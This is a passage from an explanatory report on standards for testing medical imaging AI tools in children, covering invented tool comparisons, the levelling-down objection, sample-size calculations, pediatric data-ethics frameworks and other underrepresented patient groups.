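| Tool | Sick adults detected | Sick children detected | Proportional numbers | Equal precision | Equal performance | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 of 240 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | Yes | No | Unclear | Not shown for children |
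| B | 137 of 196 (70%) | 137 of 196 (70%) | No | Yes | Yes, to within about 9 points | No |
| C | 186 of 196 (95%) | 172 of 196 (88%) | No | Roughly | No | Yes |

Tool A has a proportional test set, but its true sensitivity in children could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Erdman and colleagues ask instead for precise results in the age groups a tool is meant for. Equal precision is a reasonable goal for a test, but a tool tested this way can still perform poorly, as tool B does.

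Equal performance across patient groups is the most intuitive standard of fairness. In comments to the FDA, ACR (2025) recommends monitoring error rates by patient group to confirm that none is "disproportionately affected". This is a sensible way to spot problems, but choosing tools by equal performance would favor tool B over tool C, even though B misses 18 more of every 100 sick children and 25 more of every 100 sick adults.

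A developer could also achieve equality by making adults' results worse. In the invented test of 1,000 radiographs, raising the adult threshold until sensitivity fell from 90% to the children's 60% would close the gap. The model would then miss 72 more sick adults, and no child would benefit. If equality is valuable in itself, then making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find hard to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

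The objection is weaker when patients compete, as they do in the triage queue. There, better detection in adults made the child wait longer, so the gap between the groups harmed children. Even then, using a good tool for children is a better remedy than making the adult tool worse.

Equal performance may also be impossible if children's images are harder to read, even for the best possible model.

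A minimum standard avoids levelling down, because making adults' results worse never helps a tool to pass in children. It can also take fewer children than a precise estimate if the tool is good. For a minimum sensitivity $f$ and a true sensitivity $S$, the number of sick children needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)} + 0.84\sqrt{S(1-S)}\right)^2}{(S-f)^2}$$

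If the minimum sensitivity is 80%, showing that a tool meets it takes about 107 sick children when the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, and about 470 when it is 85%.

Choosing the minimum is difficult. Suppose a radiologist detects 80% of children's fractures, and a tool used as a second reader detects 60%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 8% of fractures, so together they detect 92%. A minimum of 80% for the tool alone would prohibit it, even though children would be better off with it unless false alarms outweighed the gain. The minimum should therefore apply to children's care with the tool, judged against their care without it.

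This is the most defensible of the four standards for deciding whether to use a tool. Equal precision is still a good guide to planning the test, and a performance gap is a good reason to look for a cause.

### Ethical frameworks for children's data

The ACCEPT-AI framework deals mainly with how researchers obtain and use children's data. *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, 2023) divides the framework into six parts: age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technological considerations. Assent is a child's own agreement, given alongside a parent's legal consent.

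Several recommendations apply directly to testing. Researchers should record each child's age and, where possible, stage of development. They should state whether the training and test data came from children, adults or both, and plan how to evaluate performance in children. They should also tell families whether an image can be withdrawn later, since it may be impossible to remove once a model has been trained on it.

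Muralidharan and colleagues advise researchers to use children's data only when the work meets a clear need of children. Testing an adult tool that doctors already use on children meets that condition, but adding children's scans merely to enlarge a general training set may not. They also warn against mixing adult and child data without a clear reason. The CT experiment by Liu and colleagues provides one, because training on both groups greatly improved the outlines of young children's organs and left adults' results unchanged.

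Like the reporting guidelines described earlier, ACCEPT-AI doesn't set a minimum number of children or a minimum performance level. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that it had not yet been through a formal expert consensus process. PEARL-AI (Pediatrics EthicAl Recommendations List for AI) is a more recent framework for clinicians and developers.

### Whether the arguments extend to other small groups

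Patients with dark skin have a stronger claim to testing than children in one respect. A manufacturer can legitimately label a tool "for adults", but hardly "for light skin". A skin cancer tool sold for adults is therefore also sold for adults with dark skin, and the manufacturer should have evidence for them. The argument from consent doesn't apply to most of these patients, though it does apply to patients with severe dementia.

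The market argument applies best to people with rare diseases, who are few at any age. It hardly applies to older people, who have many scans and so are attractive customers. A test set can still include too few people over 90, but a developer can usually find more.

Testers have to choose which groups to measure precisely, because equal precision becomes impossible if every combination of characteristics counts as a group. Three age bands, two sexes and four categories of skin tone make 24 groups. With 196 sick patients in each group, the test would need 4,704, and adding three types of scanner would triple that.

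Drug law suggests one way to choose which small patient groups to give priority in testing. The 2003 act exempted drugs for rare diseases from required studies in children. According to *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products*, Congress narrowed the exemption in 2017 for adult cancer drugs whose molecular target also matters in a childhood cancer. Under this rule, a biological reason to expect an effect in children can trigger a study, even if the patients are few. Regulators could likewise give priority to groups for whom there is a specific reason to expect imaging software to fail, such as infants with a large thymus or patients whose skin tone changes how a lesion looks.
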